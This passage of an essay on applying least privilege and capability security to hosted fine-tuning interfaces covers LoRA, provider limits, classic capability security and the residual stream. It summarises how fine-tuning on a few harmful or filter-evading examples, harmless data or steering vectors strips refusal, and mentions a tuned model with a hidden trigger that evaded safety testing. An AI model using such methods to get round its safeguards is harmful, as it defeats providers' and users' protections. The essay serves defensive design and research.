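# Least privilege and capability security for model customization interfaces

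## What can a customer change in a hosted model, and why limit it?

A hosted language model is an AI model that a company runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. Many providers let customers train the model further, for example to write in a house style or sort insurance claims. A customization interface is the set of operations a customer can use to alter a provider's model without holding a copy of it. Access rights are currently coarse, so a customer who may retrain a model can usually retrain it on any subject the provider's data rules permit. Computer security uses a finer standard called least privilege, which gives each user and program only the access its task needs. Whether that standard can apply inside a trained model depends on what a customer changes there.

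### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, roughly one word at a time. It computes each prediction using stored numbers called weights, which are set during training. Most weights are in large tables called matrices, which are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, multiplies it by the layer's matrices and passes the result to the next layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights that take up about 350 gigabytes. Refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, depends on the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

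Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. In the simplest kind, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. The training software computes how probable the model makes that answer, shifts the weights slightly to make it more probable, and repeats. With θ for the original weights and Δθ for the change, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as

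minimize over Δθ: Σ −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

where the sum runs over the customer's examples. The quantity to minimize is the loss. This loss covers the examples and nothing else, so training can settle on any Δθ that makes the wanted answers likelier, whatever that Δθ does to the model's behavior elsewhere.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, and each customer then needs a separate copy of the whole model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves an original weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

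W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. A and B form an adapter, a small set of numbers trained to change a model while its original weights stay fixed. B starts at zero, so the customized model is initially identical to the original.

An adapter of rank r for a d × k matrix has r × (d + k) trainable numbers, while full fine-tuning has d × k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains 131,072 at rank 16, less than 1% of that, and 8,192 at rank 1. The rank also limits how the adapter can change the matrix's output. For any input, the change is a weighted sum of the r columns of B, so a rank-1 adapter can change the output only along a single direction. The rank does not limit which direction that is or how large the change can be.

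Hu and colleagues designed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save memory and storage. On GPT-3, it cut the file for one customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They estimated that the base model plus 100 customized versions would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

### How a hosted job runs

A hosted service hides most of this machinery. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the procedure. The customer uploads a file of example prompts and answers, ideally at least 100 to 500 of them, to Google's storage. The customer then picks a base model, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and may set three numbers: how many times training passes through the file (the epochs), the size of the adapter, and a multiplier on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Google recommends leaving all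 three alone on a first job. Google trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer the address of a private endpoint, which the customer uses much like the ordinary model.

The customer never sees the weights. On its own platform, Microsoft does not let customers download a fine-tuned model, though each customer has exclusive use of its model and can delete it at any time. Providers have a commercial reason to withhold the weights, since someone with a full copy could run the model without paying and retrain it without restriction, and the provider could not take the copy back. LoRA suits this arrangement because a provider can keep one base model in memory and swap small adapters in and out as different customers send requests.

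Hosting also makes limits possible because every change to the weights passes through the provider's software, which can refuse or constrain a job. A provider has no such control over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

### Why providers want limits

A customer can undo much of a provider's safety training even through a narrow interface. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, which let them control the training data and one setting, the number of epochs. They also tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

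| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that passed content filters (highest rate over several run lengths) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

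The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five weight updates on Llama-2.

The last two rows matter most for ordinary customers. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers, which developers use to make models more helpful. A customer who trains on such data has no bad intent and may not think to test for harm afterwards. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a tutoring chatbot for high school students and assumes the model will still refuse harmful requests after training.

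Their experiments also show weaknesses in several limits that a provider might try first. Training for fewer epochs made little difference with 100 openly harmful examples. Screening the data had mixed results. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful instructions, while GPT-4 as a judge flagged all 100 examples, but no tool they tried flagged the ten examples in the third row. Adding 100 examples of proper refusals to the 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Testing the finished model was also unreliable, as one tuned version scored 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% when the prompts contained a hidden trigger.

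These models are old, and OpenAI, which received the results before publication, may have changed its defenses since. The policy conclusion is less dated. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI brief by the same team, argues that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than the provider's control of the weights would suggest. That seems right for refusal, though a host can still monitor requests and shut down a tuned model.

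### What later work has found

Later experiments confirm that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which was their threshold for weakened refusal.

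The effect on refusal depended heavily on the kind of training data. In the LoRA runs on the seven main models, general instruction data weakened refusal in all 21 runs with Alpaca, 18 of 21 with Dolly and 15 of 21 with Code-Alpaca, a collection of programming requests. School mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

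*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two models after LoRA training on the math dataset GSM8K. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but in Cao and colleagues' runs that model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after the same kind of training. Differences in training settings or safety tests may explain the difference in results. Chance also plays some part. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with only the random seed changed, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A provider therefore cannot judge a training job's effect on safety from the topic of its data alone.

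Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data weakened refusal only modestly, but harmless data that trained a model to answer what it had previously refused could do much more damage.

Cao and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on the three instruction datasets, it complied with 34% to 59% with LoRA and 54% to 84% with full fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that a restricted adapter does less damage, because the two methods ran at different learning rates. Even the LoRA rates would be unacceptable to most providers.

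They mainly wanted to know what the training had destroyed. They fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal states to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. Using the internal states at the end of the request, it still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The tuned models refused less even though their internal states still contained the information that a request was harmful, but this doesn't prove that the models use that information. If refusal can weaken while so much else stays in place, a limit that preserves most of a model might not preserve its refusals.

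### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI, whose service Qi and colleagues tested, is ending self-serve fine-tuning. According to the software vendor Tessl, the company announced in early May 2026 that it would first bar new organizations, then cut off customers who had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days, and finally end new jobs for everyone. A customer who quoted OpenAI's email in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives the last date for new jobs as January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

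Microsoft still sells tuning of OpenAI's models. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as open by invitation only. It also offers tuning of several open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Google tunes its own Gemini models in three ways: on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and the customer's scoring function rewards the good ones. Thinking Machines released Tinker in October 2025. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* describes it as a service for open-weight models that lets users build their own training methods from low-level operations. Amazon's cloud division also offers customization by reinforcement learning. Stanford HAI's brief of January 2024 listed Anthropic among the companies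 that offered customer fine-tuning or had announced plans to.

The limits differ in kind as much as in strictness:

- **Adapter size.** Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* allows sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. For tuning on example answers, Google Cloud capped the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8 in December 2025. If these numbers are LoRA ranks, as the values suggest, the top setting of 16 allows 131,072 trainable numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Tinker also trains through LoRA.
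- **Training length.** Google lets the customer choose the number of epochs. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement job once it has cost $5,000, but a customer who resumes it meets no further cost limit.
- **Loss function.** Google Cloud accepts up to 16 weighted reward functions per job, including the customer's own code. Microsoft accepts custom scoring code as well and runs it without network access, with 2 gigabytes of memory and a two-minute time limit. AWS lets customers set how many attempts the model makes at each prompt, with a default of eight.
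- **Data rules.** For preference tuning, Google caps the training file at 1 gigabyte and 10 million examples. Microsoft screened content as well by March 2025: a job failed if its training data contained harmful material above a set severity, and the finished model went through a safety test before the customer could deploy it.

Most of these rules protect the provider's machines, the customer's budget or the quality of the result. Microsoft's restrictions on scoring code, for example, limit what the code can reach on Microsoft's computers but not which answers it rewards. Tinker comes closest to limiting how far a model may drift from its original behavior. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* covers a penalty for drift, but the user sets its strength. Microsoft's data screen and safety test address harmful behavior directly, but Qi and colleagues got past the same two kinds of check on GPT-3.5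 Turbo.

### Three limits on the update itself

A provider could instead restrict Δθ, the change to the weights, in three ways. A restricted adapter forces the change into the form BA with a small rank, perhaps in only a few chosen matrices. Freezing layers keeps Δθ at exactly zero wherever the provider wants no change. A bounded update must stay inside a region set in advance, for instance below a maximum overall size. The provider's own software computes the update, so it can check any of these conditions on every job. It is much harder to establish what a condition on the weights implies for the model's behavior, and the five updates that raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50% are a reason for caution.

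## What do least privilege and capabilities mean in computer security?

Operating systems have limited what users and programs can do since the 1960s, when many people began sharing one large computer. Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from that experience in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The best known is least privilege, the principle that programs and users should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job."

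The main purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from an accident or error. For example, a program that can write to only one file can damage only that file. Least privilege also shortens investigations, because auditors who suspect misuse of a privilege need to examine only the programs that held it.

Four of the other principles matter here. Complete mediation means checking every access. Saltzer and Schroeder apply it even to start-up, crash recovery and maintenance, and they are wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the right may have changed since. Fail-safe defaults means that nobody has access until someone grants it. A design mistake in such a system will probably lock out a legitimate user, who will complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets someone in, possibly without anyone noticing.

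Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection software as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use rarely reveals unwanted access paths, so someone has to inspect the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is little of it. Psychological acceptability means making the controls easy enough that people routinely apply them correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

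### Access control lists and capabilities

To apply least privilege, a system has to record who may do what. The access matrix, which Butler Lampson described in 1971, has a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), give a small example with three users and three Unix files:

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
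|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

An access control list is one column of this table, stored with the file. The list for /etc/motd contains Bob and Carol, each with the right to read. To open the file, a program supplies the file's name, and the operating system checks whether the program's user is on the list.

A capability system stores the table of access rights by row, so each user or program holds its own rights. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. Bob has one capability for reading /etc/passwd and another for reading /etc/motd. When his program reads one of these files, it presents the matching capability, and the system has no list of users to search.

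*Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, describes one way to make such references unforgeable. Each word of memory has an extra bit that is on only if the word contains a capability. Ordinary instructions that write to a word turn its bit off. A program can use a special instruction to store a capability it already holds, but it cannot make one out of ordinary data.

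Because the rows and the columns contain the same facts, many computer scientists came to regard the two designs as equivalent. Miller and colleagues disagree. The table is a snapshot, and a security system also needs rules for how the entries can change. They compare systems on seven properties, given here in plain words:

| | Property | Unix and Windows NT file permissions | Object capabilities |
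|---|---|---|---|
| A | Referring to a resource always brings the right to use it | no | yes |
| B | Running programs can create new programs that each have their own rights | no | yes |
| C | Each program manages the rights it holds, instead of an owner editing a list for each resource | no | yes |
| D | A program must choose which of its rights to use for each access | no | yes |
| E | A resource can itself be a program that holds rights | no | yes |
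| F | A program can pass a right only to a program it already has access to | no | yes |
| G | The system can protect new resources individually as they appear | yes | yes |

The last column describes object-capability systems, where programs and resources are "objects" that hold references to one another. Miller and colleagues classify nearly every capability system ever built as an object-capability system.

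Least privilege needs both B and G. In principle, an access control list could name individual running programs, but programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep the lists current. In practice, the lists name people or accounts, so every program Alice starts gets all of her rights. Without G, rights are too coarse. For example, the "POSIX capabilities" of some Unix systems, which are not capabilities in the sense used here, are a fixed set of switches. One switch lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine, but no switch grants that right for just a single file.

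With an access control list, an owner can end someone's access by deleting a name and can see who has access by reading the list. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a simple capability system allows neither. If a user named Doe lets Smith read a file, Smith can store the capability anywhere and give copies to other people without Doe's knowledge. Doe's only remedy is to destroy the file, which also cuts off everyone Doe still trusts. Saltzer and Schroeder suggested using capabilities only in the lowest layer of the system and access control lists above it.

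### Confinement

Property F limits the copying that worried Saltzer and Schroeder. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are now three objects, and Alice wants to let Bob use Carol. Alice has to send Bob a message that contains a capability for Carol, and messages can travel only along capabilities. Alice therefore needs access to both of them first:

before: Alice → Bob, Alice → Carol

after: Alice → Bob, Alice → Carol, Bob → Carol

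Miller and colleagues use this rule to derive confinement, which means preventing a program from passing information or access outside a set boundary. In a diagram with objects as dots and capabilities as arrows, the new arrow joins Bob to Carol, who were already connected through Alice. The only other way to add arrows is for an object to create a new object, which gets its first capabilities from its creator. Neither step can connect two groups of dots that had no connection before. A group of programs that starts with no connection to the rest of the system therefore cannot create one by sending messages to each other, however hostile the programs are.

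Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses this reasoning to confine a program from an untrusted supplier. Max sells a calculator program, and Cassie wants to run it on confidential figures. Max delivers the code inside a "factory", an object that can start new calculators but holds no capabilities to the outside world. Cassie checks that the factory is genuine, uses it to start a calculator and gives the calculator all its initial capabilities. The calculator cannot send the figures to Max unless Cassie gives it a capability that leads to him. The method does not work for a calculator that is already running, for example on Max's website, because Cassie cannot know what else it is connected to.

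### Revocation and attenuation

Confinement determines whether Bob can get access to Carol at all. Alice may also want to lend access temporarily, which requires revocation, or ending access granted earlier. Object-capability systems do this with a pair of small go-between objects called forwarders.

Alice creates two linked forwarders, F and R, gives Bob a capability for F and keeps R. Any message Bob sends to F goes through R to Carol, so Bob can use F as if it were Carol:

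Bob → F → R → Carol

To end Bob's access, Alice tells R to stop forwarding, and R drops its reference to Carol. Bob still has a capability for F, but F no longer does anything. If Bob gave F to someone else, that person loses access too. Redell's thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), described this method in its work on the conflict between sharing access freely and withdrawing it later. The method depends on property E because F and R are programs that stand in for a resource.

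The method cannot erase copies Bob has already made, and it fails if Carol ever replies to a message with a direct reference to herself. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of Redell's proposal but thought it would help only slightly with tracking who had access.

A holder can also use a forwarder to pass on a weaker version of a right, which is called attenuation. In an example from Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, an architect named Alice shares a file of blueprints with a builder named Bob. Direct access would let Bob overwrite the blueprints, so Alice creates a forwarder that passes on only read requests, then puts a revocable forwarder in front of it. Bob can read the file until Alice revokes his access, but he can never write to it.

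A simple forwarder restricts access to one object, but that object may return capabilities for other objects. A membrane is a forwarder that wraps each returned capability in another forwarder, so the same restriction covers everything Bob can reach through it.

Murray tested several of these designs with mathematical models and found that some were secure in one kind of system but lost their security properties in another, for instance when many programs ran at once instead of one at a time. Anyone who borrows such a design therefore has to check it again in the new system.

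### The confused deputy

A program can do harm even when it has only the permissions it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates programmers' code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so its staff changed the compiler to record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.

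SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the name of the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could reject files outside the customer's own directory, but sending output to another directory is useful. It could reject any file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX did not exist when programmers wrote the output code. It could reject BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

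Tymshare added a way for the compiler to tell the operating system whether it was using its own license or the customer's permission. Other programs soon needed to choose among more than two sources of permission. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Each of the compiler's permissions was justified, but it used one for the wrong purpose because it had no way to separate its own access from the customer's. A confused deputy is a program led to use its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

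Capabilities prevent this confusion. The compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it only to write statistics. The customer supplies a capability for the debugging output instead of a file name. A customer without a capability for BILL can't direct the output there, so the compiler needs no rule about BILL.

Properties A and D explain the difference. Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for access that a program exercises without selecting it, as the compiler did when it asked to open BILL. Making programs select their access helps but does not fully solve the problem. If a program tries every permission it holds until one works, a customer can still direct it to the wrong resource. It is safest for the customer's request to carry the reference to a resource and the right to use it together.

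### Permission and authority

The Tymshare customer had no permission to write to BILL but changed it through the compiler. Miller and Shapiro describe this difference using the terms permission and authority. Permission is direct access, such as the right to read a file. Authority is all the effects someone can cause with their permissions, directly or through other components.

In the access matrix above, Bob has permission to read /etc/motd, but Alice does not. If Bob can send messages to Alice and forwards her a copy of the file whenever it changes, Alice has the authority to read it, even though her entry in the table is still empty and nobody has broken a rule.

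Two Unix commands show how a program's design affects the permissions it needs. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies one file to another. The program cp receives only the two names and has to open the files itself. Since it must work for any names the user might type, it needs permission to use all of the user's files. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` produces the same copy, but the shell, the program that interprets the user's commands, opens both files and passes the open files to cat. Cat needs no other access for this task, but Unix still runs it with all of the user's permissions.

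Miller and Shapiro consider it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority. The distinction affects what a designer has to check, because a system can list permissions, but authority also depends on what programs will do. A cautious designer can assume that every program will pass on everything it can. If Bob cannot reach a file even under that assumption, he cannot reach it at all. Otherwise he might be able to, and a more precise answer requires knowing how some of the programs behave.

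Revocable forwarders require this more precise analysis. Under the cautious assumption, R might give Bob direct access to Carol, which Alice built it not to do. A list of permissions can also understate what someone can do. Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed in 1984 to show security officers everyone with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro point out that such a list would omit Bob, who reaches Carol only through F. Authority is a better measure than permissions for preventing harm, though it is harder to establish.

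### The dispute over what capabilities cannot do

In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that a machine relying on capabilities alone could not enforce a standard military rule. Under this rule, each user and file has a secrecy level. Users may read only files at or below their own level and write only files at or above it, so that secret information never moves to a lower level.

Boebert's example has two security levels. Alice, at the low level, has a capability to write to the low file and stores a copy of the capability there. Bob, at the high level, is allowed to read the low file and finds the capability in it. He can now read secrets in the high file and write them into the low one.

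Other researchers took this as proof that capability systems could not confine programs at all. Karger (1988), in *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, described "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem" and added access checks to his own design. In 2001, Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell called revocation infeasible for capabilities modeled as unforgeable references.

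Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's example assumes programs can put capabilities wherever they can put data, which is false in nearly all capability systems. A system can instead separate the rights to read and write data from the rights to read and write capabilities, and grant only the data rights between levels. Alice can still store the capability in the low file, but Bob can read only the data there. In 2000, Shapiro and Weber published a formal verification that systems with these separate controls can enforce both confinement and the military rule. Karger acknowledged in his dissertation that one working system, KeyKOS, had achieved confinement.

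*Paradigm Regained* gives a second solution, in which a trusted go-between, Cassie, creates a one-way channel that accepts only whole numbers. She gives the low-level program an object for writing to the channel and the high-level program an object for reading from it. Through this channel, the low-level program can send numbers to the high-level one, but the high-level program can't send anything back, and neither can pass the other a capability.

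The critics were right about some systems. If a capability is only a string of bits, like a long password, a program can send it anywhere it can send data, and Boebert's argument applies unless the designers add other protections. The claim about revocation is also correct in a narrow sense. Alice cannot take away Bob's capability for F but can make it useless, so that Bob keeps the permission and loses the authority that came with it.

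The reply succeeds for object capabilities, and working systems support it. But it depends on data and capabilities being properly separated, the connections at system startup being right, and the code of every forwarder that enforces a restriction being correct. Doe also still has no easy way to find out who can reach a file, which was one of Saltzer and Schroeder's original complaints.

### Covert channels

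Restricting a program's access does not stop every leak of information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program's owner does not receive the data. The program might save the data in a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. An operating system can block both routes with ordinary access controls.

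Other routes are harder to close. If the program sends its owner a bill for each use, it can encode data in the amount. Lampson called this a legitimate channel, because the bill is supposed to reach the owner. Many systems lock a file so that one program can't write to it while another is reading it, and a program can use that lock to signal one bit at a time. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can detect the changes in speed.

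Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" for routes that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Later writers also include signals sent through file locks. With a suitable code, any effect on the machine, however small, can carry information reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

Fixing software bugs does not necessarily close a covert channel, which, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains, is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. The derivation of confinement from dots and arrows does not cover these channels, and Miller and Shapiro explicitly exclude them. Even if Cassie's calculator had no capability that leads to Max, it could still signal another of Max's programs on the same computer by varying its own workload.

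Total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program, would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical. Even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. Instead, he proposed letting a confined program call only other confined programs and software the customer trusts not to leak. The trusted software then has to block every channel, and Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

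For the channels that designers do find, Lampson proposed that the customer determine in advance what the program can send through them, including the amount of the bill. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or making pointless disk requests. Because this could use a lot of computing resources, he also suggested a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage, limiting how much information a covert channel could carry.

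## What would it mean to hold a right over part of a model?

To apply capability security to customization, a designer first has to settle what corresponds to a program, a file and an operating system. One workable translation is:

| Security term | On a customization service |
|---|---|
| Subject (the program that acts) | One training job that a customer starts |
| Resource | A set of weights, such as the adapter matrices for one layer |
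| Reference | A handle for an adapter, issued by the provider |
| Enforcer | The provider's training server |
| Permission | The right to change certain weights |
| Authority | Every change in the model's behavior that the job can bring about |
| Attenuation | Passing on a handle with tighter limits, such as a lower rank |
| Revocation | Disabling a handle, so that the server stops loading the adapter |
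| Confinement | Keeping a job's effects away from other customers and from behavior outside its task |

The subject is a job because account-wide rights are too broad. A company that tunes one model to sort invoices and another to tutor students has no reason to let either job alter the other's model.

An adapter handle is a capability only if nobody can forge it and holding it is enough to use the adapter. A service that looks up an adapter by name and then checks the customer's account is using an access control list. With capabilities, a job would instead present a handle for, say, a rank-8 adapter in layers 20 to 24. The customer could give a contractor's job a weaker handle that allows only rank 4.

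Revocation carries over well. The server computes with W₀ + BA, and when it stops adding BA, the customer gets exactly W₀ again, although the provider can't recall answers the customer has already collected. Confinement carries over only in part. Other customers still get W₀, so one customer's adapter doesn't affect their answers, but the handle doesn't confine a job's effects to its task.

The training server enforces rules only on writing, so when the model later answers a request, nothing checks what one layer passes to the next. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) places its control at that point and defines privilege as the internal computation a request can reach.

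### Rights from a prompt to a full copy

Customers can change what a model does without touching its weights, so a list of rights has to start below the adapter. This one runs roughly from the weakest right to the strongest:

| Right | What the customer may write | Who enforces the limit | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text of a request | The server that runs the model | Yes, it ends with the request |
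| Sampling settings | Numbers that control how the software picks each word from the model's predictions | The server that runs the model | Yes, it ends with the request |
| Soft prompt | Trained vectors placed in front of the request | The training server | Yes, by leaving the vectors out |
| Activation steering | A vector added to the numbers that pass between layers | The server that runs the model | Yes, by no longer adding it |
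| Adapter | The matrices A and B | The training server | Yes, by unloading the adapter |
| Chosen layers | All weights in those layers | The training server | Yes, if the provider kept the originals |
| All weights | Every weight | The training server, which can still limit the data and the length of training | Yes, if the provider kept the originals |
| Own loss function | The goal of training, for whichever weights the job may change | The training server | Yes, by discarding the result |
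| Weight export | Everything, on the customer's own machines | Nobody, once the customer has a copy | No |

Before the first layer, a model converts each word of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors that training adjusts directly, so they need not match any real words. The model's weights stay fixed. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 trainable numbers, fewer than a rank-16 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Any ordinary 20-word prompt is one possible setting of those numbers, so the right to train a soft prompt includes the right to write a prompt of the same length.

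Activation steering also leaves the weights alone. While the model is running, the server adds a fixed vector v to the numbers h that leave a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If the server does this for every word, the effect is the same as adding a constant term to that layer. A provider that forbids all weight changes but allows steering has therefore allowed something equivalent to a small weight change.

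That small change can have a large effect. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, compared the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. They averaged the differences into steering vectors and added these to the original model. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request they tested, including ones unrelated to programming, while the original model gave almost none. Overall, the steered model gave more such answers than the fine-tuned model.

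By this measure, using a right near the top of the table did more harm than training an adapter. Someone has to fine-tune a copy of the model to obtain the vectors, though, so a customer with only steering access would need to get them elsewhere. The effect also varied widely with the model's size and the choice of layer, and the output degenerated at high strengths. Even so, the number of values a customer may write is a poor guide to the harm they can do.

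A custom loss function does not fit neatly into the order either, because it widens the range of objectives a job can optimize without letting it train any more weights. Thinking Machines' Tinker, for example, gives users great freedom over the training method but trains only adapters.

### Why a limit on weights need not limit behavior

The case against treating weights like files rests on two premises:

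1. Capabilities limit what a program can cause because programs can affect each other only through the references they hold.
2. The components of a transformer, the design behind most large language models, affect each other through a shared channel. Every component writes to it, and every later component reads from it.

If both are true, a limit on which weights a job may write need not limit what the job can make the model do.

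By definition, objects in an object-capability system can affect each other only through references. Miller and Shapiro exclude Java and Smalltalk because both have mutable static variables, which different objects can read and change. Two objects can communicate through such a variable even if neither has a reference to the other, so a diagram of the references doesn't show every way objects can affect each other.

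The shared channel in a transformer is called the residual stream. It is a running list of numbers for each word of the text. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. Both read the stream and add their results to it. After layer ℓ, the stream contains

h_ℓ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_ℓ

where h₀ represents the input and Δᵢ is everything layer i has added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers. Since the contributions add up, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, the output of any component can influence any later one, even many layers away. A change to the last layer can reach the first layer too, because each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next.

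A model with just two weights shows what follows for permissions. Let

y = w₂ · w₁ · x

with x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so the output is 6. The provider freezes w₁ and lets a job train only w₂. If the job changes w₂ from 3 to −3, the output becomes −6. The frozen weight still turns 1 into 2, exactly as it did before, but the model's behavior has reversed. By setting w₂ to t/2, the job can produce any output t it likes.

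A frozen weight can protect something in this simple chain. If w₁ were 0, no information would reach w₂, and changing w₂ would make no difference. A residual stream removes that protection. When each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, the output is

y = (1 + w₂)(1 + w₁)x

With w₁ = 0, the input passes the frozen layer unchanged, and w₂ again controls the result.

Real models have billions of weights, and a small adapter cannot produce every possible output. The example shows only that freezing layers does not guarantee protection by itself. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection frozen layers and small adapters give in practice.

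One objection is that some components of a trained model interact more strongly than others. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats the residual stream as a space with many directions, where each attention head and neuron reads and writes along its own small set of them. Some pairs of components align far more closely than expected by chance, which suggests real connections between them. A provider might hope to use this map as a diagram of references.

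But the model learned these connections in training, and further training can change them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows how easily new ones can form. It describes installing an attention head in one layer and a feed-forward unit in a later one, so that the head passes information to the unit through a direction the model was not using. Many such directions are available, since four neighboring layers together used only 183, barely more than the roughly 175 in the layer that used the most. A rule that checked the two edits separately would miss the connection between them.

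Miller and Shapiro's cautious way of estimating authority therefore counts everything a transformer does as possibly within the holder's authority. A tighter estimate requires knowing what the frozen layers will do with inputs they never received in training.

### Can training put functions in separate places?

The second premise describes how the components are connected, but they could still have separate functions. If all of a model's knowledge about viruses were in one known set of weights, a right over those weights would be a right over that knowledge.

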